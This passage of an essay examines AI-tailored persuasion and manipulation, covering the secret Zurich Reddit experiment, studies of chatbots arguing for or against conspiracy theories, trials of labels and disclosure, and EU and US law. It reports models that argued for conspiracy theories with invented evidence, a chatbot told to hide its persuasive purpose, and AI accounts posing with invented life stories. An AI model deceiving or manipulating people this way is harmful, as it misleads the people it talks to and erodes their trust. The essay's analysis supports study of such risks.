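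Flooding can also make a forum useless without favouring any side. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) includes a case of comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines. Moderators and officials who hold public consultations have to read what arrives, and they don't gain any reading time when comments become easier to write. Officials who receive 50,000 individually worded replies to a consultation may have to ignore most of them, including the real ones.

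Undisclosed AI content may also reduce trust in genuine material. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70 percent of the AI-made campaign videos in one count carried no disclosure. Viewers who know this have some reason to doubt genuine footage as well. News sites in several African countries ran articles by a supposed expert named "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI counted 53 articles under that name but could find no credible evidence that he exists. Readers who learn about this may trust the sites' real contributors less.

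The quiz experiment measured, on a small scale, how such distrust spreads. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice, which was often correct, 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Part of the gap may exist because people who resist once are more sceptical in general. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1 against 60.0 percent), so people seem to have held wrong arguments against Claude but not against human partners.

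## When a tailored argument is manipulation

A tailored argument can wrong its reader even if it barely changes anyone's mind. Alshomary and colleagues warned of manipulation in their 2021 paper, but they considered their experiment "too fundamental" for the issue to be critical yet and left it to future work.

Two years later, Alshomary wrote in the thesis that changing people's minds is manipulation "only when done deceptively". Alshomary concluded that people therefore have a right to know if a system has used their beliefs to write an argument, and that developers should build systems whose workings people can understand.

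This amounts to a *concealment test*, under which persuasion is manipulation if it hides something from the person and acceptable otherwise. The test covers more than lying. A program that secretly reads someone's old posts before arguing with them hasn't lied, but under the thesis it would still have to disclose what it did.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The philosopher Robert Noggle sorts accounts of manipulation into three groups. One group defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as a subliminal image would. This definition fits written arguments poorly, because a reader has to understand an argument before it can have any effect. Under it, almost no written argument is manipulative unless every emotional appeal counts as bypassing reason, and then many ordinary speeches would be manipulative too.

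Another account treats manipulation as *trickery*. The manipulator tries to put someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. In Noggle's version, what counts as faulty is judged by the manipulator's standards. A campaigner who says that a whale species is nearly extinct is manipulating people if she knows the species is plentiful, but is only mistaken if she believes what she says. It is unclear whether a language model has standards of its own, so whether a generated argument is manipulative depends mostly on what the person instructing the model believes.

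Manipulation can also be *pressure* that falls short of force, such as nagging or making someone feel guilty. A chatbot that keeps repeating a request until the user gives in would be manipulating the user, even if every message was honest.

### Four difficult cases

Suppose a campaign against a nuclear plant knows that a woman's brother died of leukaemia. It sends her a vivid story about a child with the disease who lived near a reactor, with a note explaining that an AI wrote the message and chose the story because of her family history. The campaign has hidden nothing, so the message passes the concealment test. Under the trickery account, the message is manipulative if the campaign knows that the plant is safe and wants her to fear it anyway. If the plant is leaking, her fear is reasonable and the message is a warning, though a cruel one.

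The test can also be too strict. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the US constitution in the Federalist Papers under the name "Publius". Readers could judge their reasons without knowing who had written them. But if Publius had claimed to be a farmer who had suffered under the old system, readers would have relied on an invented experience. Hiding a fact therefore seems to matter most when knowing it would change how readers weigh the argument.

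A system can also mislead with true statements by selecting only those that support one side. This is acceptable in court, where everyone knows that a lawyer argues for one side and another lawyer replies. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may expect a balanced answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. Even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy, people's belief in the theory rose by about 5 points out of 100. Checking each sentence for accuracy would not have prevented this, but telling people that the chatbot was arguing for one side might have helped.

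The hardest case for belief-based generation is an argument the system would not offer to someone with different beliefs. A campaign for a wind farm might write to conservationists about emissions and to landowners about rent. If both points are true, each group has received a real reason, and good teachers and doctors also adapt what they say to their listeners. But the system picked each reason because it was likely to work, and would have picked a bad one if that were likely to work. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that such carelessness about whether people get good reasons is what makes influence manipulative. One practical check is whether the campaign would be willing to show each group the other's letter. It could show them the letters about emissions and rent, but not letters promising one group a small wind farm and the other a large one.

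### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers 1,061 posts, or 478 after excluding those that were later deleted.

The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, language models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned the forum's award for changing someone's view. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment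 for harmful content.

| Replies | Share that earned the award | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Written by people | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The human figure includes careless replies, so it is easy to beat. But the personalised replies also did better than about 98 percent of the forum's most successful regular commenters. The inferred traits made little visible difference. If the groups were of equal size, the 95 percent interval for the effect of personalisation runs from about 7 points worse to 9.5 points better, so the experiment can't show whether the traits helped.

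Some of the accounts used invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the forum's moderators, who said the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The summary does not report results for these comments separately, so readers cannot tell how much of the success came from the arguments and how much from the invented experiences.

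### Objections and the university's response

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the study was too important not to do and would have been impossible if they had disclosed the use of AI. The moderators replied that other researchers had asked them first and received help. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented.

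There was also a dispute about what the university had approved. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators say the ethics commission authorised "values based arguments" and the team switched to personalised ones without asking again. Arguments based on general values would have been closer to the Moral Debater's and would not have needed a profile of each poster.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop taking part in the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, calls the experiment unquestionably unethical. Reddit's chief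 legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users.

The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. When the moderators asked it to block publication, it replied that this was outside its powers and would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. After the story spread, the university promised a stricter review process, as Retraction Watch reported. The researchers then decided not to publish and stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

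The experiment fails the concealment test, but the test doesn't distinguish between more and less serious concealment. The false life stories were the worst, because posters could reasonably give more weight to a claim about abuse from someone who said they had counselled victims. The hidden profiles invaded people's privacy, whether or not they made the replies more persuasive. Judging by later trials of AI labels, hiding that an AI wrote the text may have had the least effect on posters' opinions, though it broke the forum's rules. The posters had invited others to change their minds, but they had not agreed to be subjects in an experiment.

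### Persuasion that people agree to

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used tailored arguments to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, a purpose few people would object to. GPT-4 Turbo talked with 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory and responded to each person's own reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent, and the reduction was still there two months later.

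In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had found that their analysis did not apply the screening criteria as described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. *Science* was still checking this when it published the notice.

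Replications make it unlikely that the finding is an artefact of those errors. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a test with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with discussing something else or reading a fact sheet. In *Just the facts*, the effect persisted in most of eight versions of the conversation. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic beliefs. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, supported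 that study.

These participants had agreed to a conversation as part of a research study, but that did not mean they had agreed to have their minds changed. A public chatbot can ask for more explicit consent. Users of DebunkBot, the one that grew out of this research, can tell its purpose from its name.

Another use is to help both sides of a dispute understand each other. The thesis proposes maximising agreement as the goal of debate technology, whereas Project Debater's goal was to win. A mediator could show everyone the same set of arguments, some based on care and fairness and others on loyalty, authority and purity. This would need no profiles, and nobody would be steered by a hidden selection. The liberals and conservatives who tested the Moral Debater read all the versions of each argument but only ranked them, so the study doesn't show whether reading them all brings people closer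 together.

### Labels and disclosures

The most common safeguard is a label saying that an AI wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested one on 1,601 Americans, who each read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Dolan (2025) describes a similar finding in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, where debunking conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

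In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent AI label. Another group saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

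| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because at least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, even without a label. They had not known the instructions, however, and those who saw the card argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not become angrier or leave sooner.

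The study does not show how much of the chatbot's effect was manipulation. Half of the effect disappeared when people knew what the chatbot was doing, but suspicion can also make people discount good reasons, and the study did not measure whether those who resisted ended up with more accurate views. The card also revealed an order to conceal, which would make almost anyone suspicious, so a card that disclosed only an honest campaign's purpose might have less effect. In real life, people might stop noticing such cards after seeing many of them, and a dishonest campaign could lie on them.

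The thesis calls for telling people how a system has used their beliefs, but neither trial tested this kind of disclosure. The closest evidence comes from Carrella and colleagues, who found that pop-up warnings about personality targeting did not remove the advantage of targeted adverts.

### Refusals, accuracy and limits on profiling

A developer can also train a model to refuse. In one experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told four models to argue for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and allowed the models to invent evidence.

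| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, so people who talked to it believed the theory less afterwards. All four models are now old, but the comparison shows that a capable model can resist such instructions and that most of the four did not. A refusal protects people only from those who use the model that refuses. ChatGPT refused to help an operator with a campaign against a Japanese politician, but the operator seems to have run the campaign anyway.

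Requiring accuracy worked fairly well. Without the requirement, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points when told to argue for them and lowered it by 12.9 when told to argue against them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the increase shrank to 4.6 points, while the reduction was still 11.0. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model, restricted to facts, ended up arguing against the theory. The instruction is a safeguard only if the developer builds it in, because someone who wants to mislead people would leave it out. The remaining 4.6-point increase also shows that truthful claims can still mislead.

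Readers' own judgement is a poor safeguard. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that argued against them, and rated its arguments as stronger. Correcting the false claims in a second conversation worked much better, and reduced belief in the conspiracy theories to below its starting level.

Limits on profiling would probably do little to reduce persuasion, since profiles added little in the large political trials and made no clear difference in Zurich. Privacy is the stronger reason for such limits. A list of guesses about someone's religion, politics and fears can harm that person if it leaks, even if it is useless for writing arguments.

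### What the law covers

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

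A tailored political message would rarely meet all these conditions. A shift of a few points in someone's opinion is not yet a decision, and it would be hard to prove significant harm from one changed vote. The leukaemia letter might be illegal if it drove the woman to do something harmful, but probably not if it only frightened her.

Article 50, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. This disclosure made no difference in the trials. The EU's regulation on political advertising is stricter and requires political adverts to be labelled and to name their sponsor. If personal data determined who saw an advert, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic behind the selection. Since October 2025, online targeting with personal data has also required separate, explicit consent, and the regulation bans profiling based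 on sensitive data such as political opinions. But the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most relevant to belief-based generation. It prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data from which someone could infer those opinions or beliefs. A list of a person's stances on abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty clearly falls under the rule. Another exception, for data that people have plainly made public, might cover the stances on a Debate.org profile, but it is much harder to apply to opinions that a model has guessed from someone's posts.

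US law has more gaps. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a sale, but operators can comply by disclosing that it is a bot. A Texas provision on "manipulation of human behavior", in force since January 2026, prohibits only AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. California's privacy law treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive data but does not list political opinions, and it applies to businesses rather than political campaigns.

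### What developers do

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for handling dangerous capabilities, listed persuasion as one of four risks to assess before releasing a model. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people or help swing elections. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

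This fits the evidence that influence operations mostly lack an audience, which a pre-release test of persuasiveness would not detect. But monitoring finds misuse only after it has started. It also gives no warning when a new model is much more persuasive than the last, a difference the 77,000-person trial found between two versions of GPT-4o.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a capability that could require extra safeguards. The addition focuses on models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

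European rules have since made it harder for developers to leave persuasion out of formal risk assessments. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks under the AI Act. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. This could include a campaign that tailored arguments to millions of voters, but not the manipulation of a single ordinary person.
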